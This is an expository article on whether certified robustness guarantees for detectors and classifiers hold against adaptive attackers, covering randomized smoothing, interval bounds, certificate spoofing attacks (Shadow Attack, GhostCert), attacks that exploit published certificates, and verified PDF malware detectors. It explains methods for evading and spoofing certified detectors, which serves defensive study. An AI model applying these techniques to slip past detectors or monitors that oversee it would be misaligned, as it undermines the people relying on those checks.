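# Do certified robustness guarantees for detectors hold against adaptive adversaries?

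## What a robustness certificate for a detector promises

A detector is a classifier that decides whether an input is bad or acceptable. Examples include spam filters, antivirus scanners, and newer detectors that look for deepfakes, machine-written text, forbidden requests to a language model, or signs of misbehaviour in an AI system's actions. In nearly all of these uses, someone gains when a bad input gets through and can keep changing the input until it does. A robustness certificate addresses this problem with a mathematical proof that the detector's verdict stays the same for every change in a stated set, called the certified set. The proof holds against any attacker who keeps to that set, however much the attacker knows. But attackers can also make changes outside the set, and if the proof is about a mathematical model of the detector, it applies to the running software only as far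 as the software matches the model.

### Evasion and the adaptive adversary

Evasion means changing a bad input so that the detector passes it but it still does what the attacker wants. For example, a spammer might pad a message with words typical of ordinary correspondence. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the earliest known instances in the research literature to 1988, and work on spam filters to 2004.

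*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017) describes an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability. The attacker's goal is to get the lowest possible suspicion score, because an input that barely evades detection will be caught if the defender lowers the threshold slightly. The attacker may know anything from a few of the detector's verdicts to all of its parameters. Capability is the range of changes the attacker can make, expressed as a maximum distance between the original input and the altered one. For spam, the distance might be the number of words changed, because a spammer can change only so many before the message loses its meaning.

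The threat model is the set of stated assumptions about an attacker's knowledge and capability. These assumptions are judgements about what attackers will be able to do, and researchers disagree about them. Biggio and colleagues assumed that attackers could not feasibly remove content from a malicious PDF, whereas *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) includes guarantees for deletions as well as insertions.

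An adaptive adversary knows the defence and designs the attack against it. NIST classes such attacks as "white-box", meaning the attacker has full knowledge of the system. Few real attackers know this much, but analysts assume it to test a system against the worst case.

Defences without proofs have a poor record against adaptive adversaries. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. The designers of each defence claimed it was robust to attackers with full access to the model, but none had proved it. Athalye and colleagues circumvented six of the defences completely and a seventh in part, while staying within the limits that each defence's designers had set on the attacker. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr,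 Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen more defences, even though the designers had attempted to test them against adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have beaten all thirteen, so a standard set of tests would probably have missed some of the weaknesses.

Athalye and colleagues pointed out the asymmetry behind this record. An attacker needs only one attack that works, while a defender must show that none exists. Testing shows only that particular attacks failed. A proof can rule out all attacks at once, but only if someone first specifies which changes count as an attack.

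### Local and global guarantees

Write F(x) for the detector's verdict on an input x. A local certificate at x with radius r is the statement

F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r.

The double bars stand for a distance that the designer chooses beforehand. Work on images mostly uses the ℓ2 distance, which is straight-line distance computed over all the pixels, or the ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest change to any one pixel value. The certified set is then a ball around x with certified radius r. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 leaves room to change one pixel by the full 255 brightness levels, or a thousand pixels by 8 levels each. Rotating a photograph slightly changes far more pixels than that, although a person would hardly notice.

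The formula compares one verdict with another and does not include the true label. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025), a critique of how researchers present certificates, therefore describes a certificate as a bound on the distance to the nearest input that changes the class. Its example is a deliberately useless classifier that gives every input the same label with the same confidence of 0.75, so every input receives a certificate. A certificate can thus protect a wrong label, and certificate spoofing, which Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) introduced in *Breaking certified defenses*, exploits this.

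A local certificate also covers only one input x. Developers can count how many test inputs are certified, but that count is a guide to future inputs only if they resemble the test set. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, object that malware and fraud change constantly, and that an attacker may deliberately start from a sample unlike any in the test set. They propose global properties instead, which hold for all inputs.

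Monotonicity is the best-known global property. Let s(x) be the suspicion score and pick a feature j. The detector is monotonic in j if, for all pairs x and x′ that agree on every other feature,

x_j ≤ x′_j implies s(x) ≤ s(x′).

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with web pages that secretly mine cryptocurrency on a visitor's computer. Such pages tend to run many web workers (background threads), so adding workers should never make a page look less suspicious. In their example, a verifier (a program that searches for violations of this property) found that the classifier rated a page with three workers as less suspicious than the same page with one. They retrained the classifier under a constraint that ruled out this violation, and the verifier then found no other violations. The approach reduces accuracy to some extent. A detector of Twitter spam accounts with five global properties had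 a true positive rate 5.4% lower than an unconstrained model's and a false positive rate 0.1% higher.

Attackers can add harmless content to a malware program much more easily than they can remove the parts that do the damage. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) sets out the condition for a guarantee against evasion by such additions. The attacker's changes must never lower any feature, and raising a feature must never lower the detector's score. Many common features fail the first requirement. For example, in a histogram of byte frequencies, adding bytes of one kind lowers the share of all the others.

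As an example of how the second half can fail, suppose one suspicious item in an app contributes 3 to the score and the attacker adds four harmless items worth −1 each. A detector that sums the contributions gives the app −1 and may pass it, while a detector that keeps only the largest contribution still gives it 3. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, built an Android malware detector on this principle, keeping the maximum along each of many internal dimensions and feeding the result to a monotonic final stage. Adding material can never lower its score, so the guarantee has no radius limiting how much the attacker may add. The guarantee doesn't cover removal or obfuscation, which Herzog and colleagues put outside their threat model. Monotonicity also doesn't help with a malicious app that the detector scored as harmless to begin with.

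### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing produces local certificates for a classifier of any design. It builds a new classifier, g, from a base classifier, f. To classify x, g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of x, runs f on each copy, and returns the most common answer. The certificate applies to g, so an operator who wants it must run g rather than f alone.

Cohen and colleagues certify an input as follows:

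1. Run f on 100 noisy copies and take the most frequent class, A, as the candidate.
2. Run f on another 100,000 noisy copies and count the votes for A.
3. Turn the count into pA, a cautious lower bound on the probability that f answers A under noise. The chance that the true probability lies below this bound is at most 0.1%.
4. Set pB, the upper bound for any other class, to 1 − pA.
5. If pA exceeds 1/2, return A together with its radius. Otherwise abstain.

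The radius is

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

where Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With two classes, such as "malicious" and "harmless", pB equals 1 − pA and the formula shrinks to R = σΦ⁻¹(pA). Take σ = 0.5. If pA = 0.90, then Φ⁻¹(pA) is about 1.28 and R is about 0.64. If pA = 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(pA) is about 2.33 and R is about 1.16.

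The formula comes from a worst-case argument. When an attacker shifts x by δ, the noisy copies shift with it, and some votes may change. Since the theorem makes no assumption about f beyond the vote at x, the proof has to allow for the least favourable f that would have produced that vote, which is a classifier with a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. For that f, the share of votes for A falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ). In the example with pA = 0.90, a shift of length 0.5 leaves A with about 61% of the vote and the verdict stands, but a shift of 0.7 leaves about 45% and the verdict can flip. The break-even shift is 0.64. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger set than this ball without knowing more about f.

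The radius is limited because no finite number of votes can establish that pA is exactly 1. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, R stays just under 4σ, or about 1.9 in the example. More noise raises this limit but also obscures the input. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand categories, the smoothed classifier was correct and certified at radius 0.5 for 49% of images. At radius 3.0, with the best noise level for that radius, this fell to 12%, and accuracy on unaltered images fell from 67% to 44%.

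Certification is also slow, taking 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph on the hardware of the time. Predicting a class from 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds but gave no certified radius. Prediction also abstains when the votes for the two leading classes are too close to separate. It abstained on 12% of ordinary ImageNet photographs with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000.

### Interval bound propagation

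Interval bound propagation replaces each input value with a range and computes, layer by layer, the range of outputs the network can give. It needs no noise or voting.

Suppose a detector consists of one neuron with two inputs, x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.3. The neuron computes 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.5 and then applies a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Its output here is 0.8, and the detector flags anything above 0.4. If an attacker can change each input by up to 0.1, the lowest possible output is 2(0.7) − 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.5, which combines the smallest x₁ with the largest x₂. The highest is 2(0.9) − 0.2 − 0.5 = 1.1. The whole range lies above the threshold, so the verdict is certified for every change up to 0.1. If the attacker can change each input by up to 0.3, the range is −0.1 to 1.7 before the ReLU and 0 to 1.7 after it. Part of that range lies below 0.4, so the verdict is not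 certified for changes up to 0.3.

For a full layer with weight matrix W and bias b, *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) tracks the midpoint μ and half-width r of every range. The new midpoint is Wμ + b and the new half-width is |W|r, where |W| is W with its minus signs removed. In the example, the half-width is 2(0.1) + 1(0.1) = 0.3. The whole calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

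The range is exact for one neuron but usually too wide for deeper networks, because interval arithmetic treats quantities that move together as if they moved independently. If two neurons both copy a value between 0.4 and 0.6, their difference is always zero, yet interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. The method may therefore miss a valid certificate, but in exact arithmetic it never produces a false one. Gowal and colleagues dealt with the excess width by training networks so that their ranges stay narrow.

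### Estimated and verified robust accuracy

In their work on PDF malware, Chen and colleagues define two measures of a detector's robustness on a test set. Estimated robust accuracy is the share of test inputs still classified correctly after known attacks within a given distance. Verified robust accuracy is the share proved to be classified correctly under every change within that distance. The true robust accuracy lies between the verified figure, which a better proof can raise, and the estimated figure, which a better attack can only lower.

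The gap between accuracy under attack and verified accuracy can be small. When each pixel of a handwritten digit could change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, one of Gowal and colleagues' networks had an accuracy of 97.89% under attack and a verified accuracy of 97.77%. On shrunken ImageNet photographs, with changes of up to 1/255, the figures were 9.12% and 6.13%.

Estimated accuracy can mislead on its own. Gowal and colleagues show a handwritten eight that withstood an attack of 200 steps, repeated from ten random starting points. Exhaustive search then found a change within the limit that made the network classify it as a two. Another network, trained on attack examples, had an error rate of 1.34% under attack on the same digits, better than the 2.11% above, but the team's verifier could prove nothing useful about it in the time allowed. That network may be more robust, or attacks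 that nobody has tried may succeed against it.

Both measures require knowing the right answer for every test input, but an operator who receives an unknown file has only the detector's verdict and perhaps a radius.

### Five questions for any certificate

1. Which changes does it cover? A small ball in pixel space, unlimited additions to a program and the deletion of a few objects from a PDF are all legitimate certified sets, and a guarantee for one gives no assurance about the others.

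2. Which input is at the centre? Test-set certificates surround the original input. In use, a detector receives whatever the attacker chose to send, and any certificate it computes surrounds that.

3. Is the label there right? The proof establishes that nearby inputs get the same verdict, and it would do so equally well for a mistaken one.

4. What computation does the proof assume? Interval bounds are usually derived for exact arithmetic, while computers round, and the 0.1% error rate in randomized smoothing presupposes properly random noise.

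5. What happens when the system issues no certificate? Somebody has to decide whether an input without one is blocked, passed or sent to a person for review, and an attacker who can force an abstention can exploit that choice.

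## Image classifiers given certificates for wrong labels

An attacker can evade a certified image classifier only by moving the image outside the certified set around the original photograph, but can choose where the image ends up. If the classifier gives the same wrong label to the new image and every image near it, it also certifies the wrong label. Two teams have shown that this attack, called certificate spoofing, works against image classifiers, the usual test bed for certificates. Neither team disproved a certificate, and researchers disagree about how much protection certificates offer when wrong labels can be certified too.

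### The Shadow Attack

Most attacks on image classifiers search for the smallest change that flips the label. They tend to end just across the boundary between two classes, where noisy copies of the image get different labels and a smoothed classifier gives a tiny radius or abstains. The Shadow Attack of Ghiasi and colleagues instead allows changes far larger than the certified radius and limits only what a viewer would notice, such as abrupt jumps between neighbouring pixels, a large shift in overall level, or a shift in colour. The change resembles a soft shadow or different lighting, and its ℓ2 size is large because slight alterations add up over many thousands of pixels. The picture still looks natural, though Ghiasi and colleagues supported this with sample images rather than a test on viewers.

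To get a certificate for a wrong label, an attack must alter an image so that the classifier gives the same wrong label to all nearby images as well. Against randomized smoothing, the attack looks for an image whose noisy copies mostly get the same wrong label. In one example, a smoothed classifier gave an unaltered ImageNet photograph a certified radius of 0.13, then mislabelled the altered version and gave it a radius of 0.24. In another, an altered photograph of a black swan was labelled as a hook.

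Ghiasi and colleagues attacked smoothed classifiers for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Leaving aside images on which the classifier abstained, the attack always found a misclassified version. A stricter variant that could only lighten or darken pixels succeeded on 98.5%. These are the mean certified radii they measured:

| Images | Noise level σ | Unaltered images | Attacked images |
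|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the wrong labels came with larger certificates than the right ones at every noise level. On ImageNet, the two were about equal at σ = 0.25, and the spoofed certificates were clearly smaller at higher noise levels. The paper's general statement that attacked images received larger radii on average is therefore too strong. To save computation, Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten of the 999 wrong classes for each ImageNet photograph, so a full search might have found larger certificates.

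Mean radii can be misleading. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) proves that a classifier which always gives the same answer can reach any average radius, however large, if it votes on enough noisy copies of each image. The paper also shows that a few easy images can pull the average up strongly. At σ = 1, raising the share of votes for the right class from 0.99 to 0.999 adds as much to an image's radius as raising it from 0 to 0.76. For spoofing, the spread of the radii matters more than the means. At σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation was 0.23 for unaltered images and 0.14 for attacked ones, while the means differed by 0.18. The two groups overlapped heavily, so no cut-off on the radius would have separated them.

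Training on attack images did not remove the problem. Ghiasi and colleagues repeated the test at σ = 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 model trained this way. The mean radius for unaltered images rose from 0.47 to 0.60, but attacked images still had a mean radius of 0.65.

Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked networks trained with CROWN-IBP, a method based on interval bounds whose certificates, unlike those from randomized smoothing, involve no randomness. For each network, they compared the share of unaltered CIFAR-10 images that got the right label with a certificate to the share of attacked images that got a wrong label with a certificate. For the larger networks, these shares averaged 46% and 50% at a certified ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, and 29% and 33% at a radius of 8/255. Results for the smaller networks were similar, so on average these models certified wrong labels on attacked images more often than they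 certified correct labels on unaltered ones. (The paper's text gives a spoofing rate of roughly 15% at the smaller radius, which does not match the results in its tables.) When Ghiasi and colleagues aimed the attack at misclassification alone, instead of at the certificate, its failure rate was about 50% higher.

### GhostCert

*Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates* (Vo, Haq and colleagues, 2025) tests whether spoofing requires changes as large as the Shadow Attack's, which a person might notice. Its attack, GhostCert, changes only the parts of a photograph that most influence the classifier's decision, and follows the natural outlines of objects. The attacker knows the network, its parameters and the noise level. In one example, the unaltered photograph had a certified radius of 0.40. The Shadow Attack moved it an ℓ2 distance of 13.28 to obtain a radius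 of 1.14 for the wrong label, while GhostCert obtained 1.23 with a distance of 4.

The radius of 1.23 appears to be the largest the classifier could issue. Vo and colleagues certified each image with 1,000 noisy copies, while Cohen and colleagues used 100,000. If all 1,000 copies agree, the lower bound on the vote is 0.001^(1/1000), or about 0.993. Φ⁻¹(0.993) is about 2.46, so the radius at σ = 0.5 is 1.23. More copies could have given a larger radius to the attacked image, and to any unaltered image with a nearly unanimous vote.

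For each defence and noise level, Vo and colleagues used 100 ImageNet photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly and certified. They allowed GhostCert ℓ2 changes of 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 and attacked three smoothed defences:

- a single network;
- an ensemble of three networks that pool their scores;
- DensePure, which uses a diffusion model to remove the noise from each copy before a large image classifier labels it.

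Against the ensemble at σ = 0.25, GhostCert succeeded on almost 100% of images when any wrong label counted as success, while the Shadow Attack levelled off at about 40%. When the attack had to produce a specific wrong label, GhostCert succeeded on over 80% of images and the Shadow Attack on just over 20%. GhostCert's success rate with specific labels fell at higher noise levels but stayed well above the Shadow Attack's. Against DensePure at σ = 0.25, GhostCert succeeded on 30% to 100% of images, depending on the size of change allowed, compared with 30% to 65% for the Shadow Attack. Vo and colleagues still judged DensePure the most effective of the three defences.

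When any wrong label was allowed, the spoofed certificates for the single network had radii close to or larger than those of the original photographs. The same was true of the ensemble at σ = 0.5, but at σ = 1.0 its spoofed certificates were smaller than its genuine ones. Against DensePure, GhostCert's certificates were about the same size as the Shadow Attack's or slightly smaller.

The success rates for "any wrong label" may be somewhat inflated. Vo and colleagues define success as misclassification in the main text, but their appendix counts every image that the classifier no longer certifies under its original label, which would include abstentions. The rates for a chosen label count only images certified as the attacker's target, so they do not have this problem. All the DensePure results are for "any wrong label".

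In the chosen-label tests on the single network, the classifier often abstained. At σ = 0.5, GhostCert made it abstain on 84% of images when the change was of size 2 and on 45% when it was of size 10. At σ = 0.25, the share never exceeded 20%. Vo and colleagues attribute the abstentions to changes too small to reach the target class, which leave the image near a boundary between classes, where the votes split.

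A small supplementary test casts doubt on how much the careful choice of region contributes. On 20 images, Vo and colleagues compared choosing the region carefully with changing a random half of the pixels. When any wrong label would do, the careful choice succeeded on 35% of images at size 2 and the random choice on 33%, and both succeeded on 90% at size 10. The careful choice helped only when the attacker had to produce a particular wrong label. At size 10, it then succeeded on 30% of images, against 5% for the random choice.

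Vo and colleagues also ran a user study on Amazon's crowdworking site. Workers saw pairs of successful attack images, one from GhostCert and one from the Shadow Attack, and picked the more natural one. GhostCert's images won 74% of the votes when the changes were smallest and between 58% and 69% at the larger sizes. The study shows that GhostCert's images look more natural than the Shadow Attack's, but it does not measure how often a person who sees only the altered photograph would suspect anything.

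These rates do not carry over directly to detectors. An attacker on ImageNet can use any of 999 wrong labels, whereas a detector that outputs "malicious" or "harmless" has only one wrong label for a malicious input.

### Why the spoofed certificates are true

Both teams stress that the certificates they obtained are correct. For the photograph that GhostCert moved a distance of 4, one certificate covers every image within 0.40 of the original, and the other covers every image within 1.23 of the altered version. These two regions don't overlap, because 0.40 + 1.23 = 1.63 is less than 4. Both certificates can therefore hold, whereas if the regions overlapped, any image in both would need two different labels.

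By the same reasoning, an attacker who wants a spoofed certificate of radius R′ for an image with certified radius R must change the image by at least R + R′, whatever the method. Larger genuine certificates therefore force larger changes, but they don't guarantee that anyone will notice them. The Shadow Attack's changes were many times larger than the radii in question.

Cullen and colleagues state as a theorem that a certificate of a given size may belong to a correct or an incorrect label, so its existence gives no information about whether someone has attacked the input. For an attacked photograph, the nearest other class may even be the correct one. Cullen and colleagues allow that attacked inputs may tend to have smaller radii, because they often lie near boundaries, and that operators might use this to rank inputs by risk, but they call this a heuristic without theoretical backing.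 The Shadow Attack's results support their caution, since attacked images had a smaller mean radius than clean images on ImageNet at the two higher noise levels but a larger one on CIFAR-10.

A third kind of certificate makes the reason easy to see. A Lipschitz bound L is a limit on how fast a network's scores can change as its input changes. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks built to have a known L, give the certified ℓ2 radius as

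R = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L).

With L = 1 and a lead of 2 points, the radius is 1.41. The formula contains only the network's scores and the bound L, so an image that gives a wrong class a large lead gets a large radius, just as a unanimous vote for a wrong class does under randomized smoothing. Brau and colleagues point out that certifying correctness as well would require access to the true label while the system is in use, and in their judgement "no current paradigm comes close".

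Spoofed certificates thus differ from the false certificates that randomized smoothing occasionally issues by chance. *LipNeXt* (2026), which extends Lipschitz certificates to networks with a billion parameters, treats that error rate of up to 0.1% as disqualifying for security-critical uses. Lipschitz certificates remove the chance error but would not prevent spoofing. The attack on CROWN-IBP, another method without chance errors, illustrates this.

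A theorem in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) seems to contradict Cullen and colleagues. It concerns a system that answers only when it can certify a fixed radius ε around the input, and it states that if the system answers, the input is not an adversarial example. The attacker can move an image by at most ε, so the original lies within ε of the input. The certificate guarantees that every image within ε of the input gets the same label, so the original gets that label too, and the attack has not changed it.

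The two results don't contradict each other, because Mangal and colleagues assume the attacker stays within ε of the original input, while Cullen and colleagues assume no such limit. GhostCert changed its photograph by a distance of 4, but at σ = 0.5 the system could certify a radius of at most 1.23, so the theorem does not apply to that attack. Where the theorem does apply, it guarantees only that the altered input gets the same label as the original, which may itself be wrong.

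### A certificate in one distance, an attack in another

A change can also escape a certificate by being small in a different sense from the one the certificate uses. Cullen and colleagues have a second theorem on this. Suppose a certificate covers an ℓp ball of radius r_p around an input with d values, and the attacker measures changes in ℓq. The certificate stops ruling out attacks once the attacker's budget r_q exceeds

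min(d^(1/q − 1/p), 1) · r_p.

Beyond that point a successful attack may or may not exist.

An ℓ2 certificate of radius r covers all changes by an ℓ∞ attacker only up to r/√d per value, where d is the number of values in the input. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, each from 0 to 1. Changing all of them by t has an ℓ2 size of t√150,528, or about 388t, so a radius of 1.0 covers such changes only up to t = 1/388, or about 0.0026. Image files usually store brightness in 255 steps, so this is about 0.66 of one step. Changing every value by one step has an ℓ2 size of about 1.5, which is outside the certificate, though no viewer could see the change.

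A larger ℓ2 radius doesn't easily make up the difference. A common ℓ∞ test allows every value to change by up to 8 steps, and an ℓ2 certificate would need a radius of about 12.2 to cover all such changes. With σ = 1.0 and 100,000 noisy copies, randomized smoothing can certify a radius of just under 4 at best. Certificates in ℓ∞ have the opposite weakness. One with a radius of 8/255 covers an ℓ2 ball of radius only 0.031, because changing a single value by 9 steps leaves the certified set.

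The mismatch appears in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), which describes a detector of malicious network traffic. Its threat model lets the attacker change selected traffic features by up to 0.05, 0.15 or 0.30 in ℓ∞, but its certificate is in ℓ2. The certified radius alone doesn't reveal this difference, but the paper states it and warns against reading the certificate as full protection from the attacker it describes.

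### Certified sets that contain a different true label

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows that there is a limit to how large a set defenders should certify. A large enough set includes images that truly belong to another class, and a classifier certified on that set must still give them the original image's label.

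Researchers tested a handwritten-digit classifier with a verified accuracy of 87% under ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.4, on a scale where 1 turns black into white. They altered digits within that limit so that people would read them differently. In one illustration, which limits the number of changed pixels instead, changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5. The certified model agreed with human labellers on 60% of the digits altered by a program and 12% of those altered by hand, where guessing among ten digits would achieve about 10%. The changes made by hand altered the human label in 88% of cases. The proof held throughout, and the model was wrong because it kept its original answer when the correct label had changed.

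The experiment works only on digits, because no other vision task had models with such large certified sets. But the conflict applies to photographs too. Tramèr and colleagues show an ImageNet picture of a goldfinch with the bird replaced by a pineapple, an ℓ2 change of 19. The Shadow Attack's change in the example above, which was meant to go unnoticed, had a size of 13.28. A certificate large enough to rule out changes like the Shadow Attack's would come close to covering changes like the pineapple replacement.

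Choosing a better distance is difficult for a similar reason. An ideal distance would always place images with the same true label closer together than images with different labels. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly, since anyone who had it could give a new image the label of its nearest labelled example.

### What published certificates give away

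A certificate also contains information that an attacker can use. It marks out a region where the label cannot change, so the attacker need not search there. If the attacker already has a mislabelled image, its certificate shows how far that image can move back towards the original and keep the wrong label. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used both facts in an attack that sought the smallest change that would make the model misclassify an image with a nonzero certificate.

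On smoothed CIFAR-10 classifiers at σ = 0.5, this attack found a smaller change than any of the four rival methods for 87% of the images attacked. Its median change was 0.83, compared with 0.92 for projected gradient descent, a standard attack that ignores certificates. On ImageNet, its median was 1.14, compared with 2.05 for projected gradient descent, and it took about 4.5 seconds per image instead of 51. All these changes lay outside the certified sets, exceeding the certified radius by 56% on CIFAR-10 and 127% on ImageNet.

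The new attack's advantage on ImageNet is less clear than it looks from the medians, because each median covers only the images on which that attack succeeded. The new attack succeeded on 63% of images at σ = 0.5 and 52% at σ = 1.0, compared with 82% and 91% for the standard attack, so part of the difference in medians may come from the new attack failing on harder images. The CIFAR-10 comparison is better evidence that certificates help an attacker, because the success rates were close (91% and 92%). The gain there was about a tenth.

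The team advises operators to release only the predicted label. Withholding the radius is not enough, because anyone who knows the vote shares and the noise level can recompute it, and the attack still outperformed other methods when the attacker had only an estimate of the noise level. However, releasing only the label prevents operators from showing users a certificate with each answer, which is one of the main intended uses of certificates. It also does little against an attacker like GhostCert's, who has the network and can compute certificates privately.

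### "Security theater" or a minimum requirement

In their 2025 critique, Cullen and colleagues conclude that today's certificates may provide more "security theater" than security. They argue that a certificate covers only one kind of change, and does not show that a label is right or that an input is untouched. The theorems and the spoofing attacks establish this. Cullen and colleagues also argue that words such as "guarantee" and "certified defence" will lead operators to expect more and to neglect other safeguards. They accept that partial protection is better than none, but think that complacency is likely to outweigh the benefit. This prediction is plausible, but they offer no observations of operators who relied on certificates and dropped other measures. It is also hard to test at present because, by Mangal and colleagues' own account, certified defences are not in wide use.

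Mangal and colleagues argue for continuing to use ℓp certificates. They grant that the ℓp threat model is too weak in one way, because real attackers need not stay within a ball, and too strong in another, because few real attackers control every pixel. But they defend it as a minimum requirement. They argue that if a change too faint to see can flip a model's answer, the model is relying on something irrelevant to the task and is unfit for security-critical use, whatever else it can withstand. They add that nobody can formally define "looks the same to a person". A second neural network could judge similarity, but an attacker might fool both networks at once. Methods developed for ℓp balls have also proved useful elsewhere, such as in certifying classifiers against rotation by bounding the angle instead of the pixels.

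Their other main argument is that certificates end the "cat-and-mouse game" in which each new defence falls to a better attack. They support it with a theorem that no attacker who stays within ε can push the model's accuracy below its verified robust accuracy.

The theorem depends on two conditions besides the attacker staying within the perturbation limit. Inputs with different true labels must lie at least 2ε apart, and the true label must stay the same within ε of every input. The second condition fails for the handwritten digits at ε = 0.4, because a change of that size can alter the true label. The verified accuracy was 87%, but Tramèr and colleagues reduced the model's agreement with people to 12% without leaving the certified set. This does not refute the theorem, because the 87% is guaranteed only if the conditions hold. For the guarantee to be useful, ε must be small enough that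 the true label does not change and large enough to cover what attackers will do.

Mangal and colleagues establish that certificates rule out successful attacks inside the ball, provided the software carries out the proof correctly. This is an improvement over the unproved defences that Athalye and colleagues broke. But the Shadow Attack moved outside the ball, and GhostCert then did the same with smaller changes and against newer defences. Defenders have no proof there and are back to testing one attack at a time. The idea of certified robustness as a minimum requirement is easier to defend, as long as meeting it is not treated as enough. A model with no certified robustness at a tiny radius has not been proved to meet even this standard, although it may simply be hard to certify. Passing does not show that a model can handle changes in lighting, shadows or rotation.

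The two sides are also partly discussing different uses of certificates. Mangal and colleagues separate certificates used in training, in evaluation before release, and on individual inputs after release. In evaluation, where the labels are known and the images are unaltered, a certified radius measures how much an attacker must change a correctly classified image to change its label. The theorem of Cullen and colleagues applies to inputs after release, where the operator knows neither the correct label nor whether the image has been altered, and it doesn't undermine the use of certificates in evaluation. Cullen and colleagues suggest that the only reliable information after release is the absence of a certificate, which can prompt a closer look.

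A certificate's value for an individual verdict depends on whether attackers have some independent reason to stay within the certified set. Attackers who alter photographs have no such reason, because a picture can change a great deal in ℓ2 distance and still look the same to a person. Attackers who alter a malicious program or document are more constrained because it must still open and run, and a defender can try to build the certified set around that requirement.

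## A PDF malware detector verified against insertions and deletions

In 2019, Chen and colleagues defined certified sets for PDF malware by the document's structure instead of by a distance between lists of numbers. They trained detectors that provably still flag most malicious test files whatever an attacker adds to, or deletes from, one part of the document. When they tried attacks that the proofs did not cover, they got every test file past one of the verified detectors, but this took far more changes than against an ordinary detector.

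### The object tree and its paths

A PDF consists of numbered objects, such as pages, images and scripts, that refer to one another. A parser reads the file's structure by starting at an object called the root and following the references, which produces a tree. For example, the branch /Root/Pages leads to the pages, and /Root/Metadata leads to information about the document. Malicious files often contain an action that runs a script as soon as someone opens the file.

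The detectors use only the structure of this tree. Following an earlier detector called Hidost, Chen and colleagues listed the 3,514 distinct paths in their training files. They represented each document as a list of 3,514 ones and zeros, with a 1 for every path the document contains. The list leaves out the text on the pages and the code in any script.

These features suit verification because they limit what an insertion can do. However many pages an attacker adds, only the 1,195 features under /Root/Pages can change, and only from zero to one. PDFrate, another well-known detector, instead uses counts such as the number of pages. An attacker can push a count as high as the number format allows, so a verifier has no useful bound on its value.

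### Subtree distance and five properties

Chen and colleagues define the subtree distance between two PDFs as the number of subtrees directly under the root that differ. Their feature list covers 42 such subtrees. Adding a thousand pages alters only one of them, so the distance is 1 however long the document becomes. Counting changed features would give a less useful measure, since a change to the metadata can flip at most 4 features and a change to the pages up to 1,195. (The paper's formula, read literally, counts an altered subtree twice, once in its old form and once in its new form, but the paper's examples count it once.)

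Each of the following properties requires the detector to keep flagging a malicious file after a certain kind of change:

- **A:** any deletion within one subtree;
- **B:** any insertion within one subtree;
- **C:** any deletions within two subtrees;
- **D:** any insertions within 41 of the 42 subtrees;
- **E:** any insertions anywhere.

Property E resembles monotonicity but applies only to malicious files.

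Even at a distance of 1, the features under /Root/Pages alone can form 2^1195 combinations. That is too many to test one at a time, but a single interval calculation covers them all. The verifier lets every feature under /Root/Pages whose value is 0 take any value from 0 to 1, and it holds all other features fixed. If the network's verdict is "malicious" across the whole resulting range, this proves that no insertion under /Root/Pages can change the verdict. Checking property B for one file takes 42 such calculations, one per subtree, so the 3,416 malicious test files required 143,472. Deletion required only 15,672, because the average malicious file had fewer than five subtrees to delete from.

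For these calculations, the team used symbolic interval analysis, a refinement of interval bound propagation. It tracks how each neuron depends on the inputs, so quantities that move together widen the range less.

The certified sets also contain many feature lists that no working malware could have. Property A, for instance, requires the detector to flag a malicious file even after someone has deleted the malicious script itself. Chen and colleagues accept this as long as it does not make the detector flag more harmless documents. In return, the proof covers insertions and deletions that no known attack has tried.

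### Verified accuracy and false alarms

The detectors are small neural networks with two hidden layers of 200 neurons each. Chen and colleagues trained them to minimise the sum of the ordinary error on each file and the worst error that the interval calculation allowed within the certified set. They used about 13,000 files for training and 6,000 for testing, all from Contagio, a public collection of malicious and harmless PDFs.

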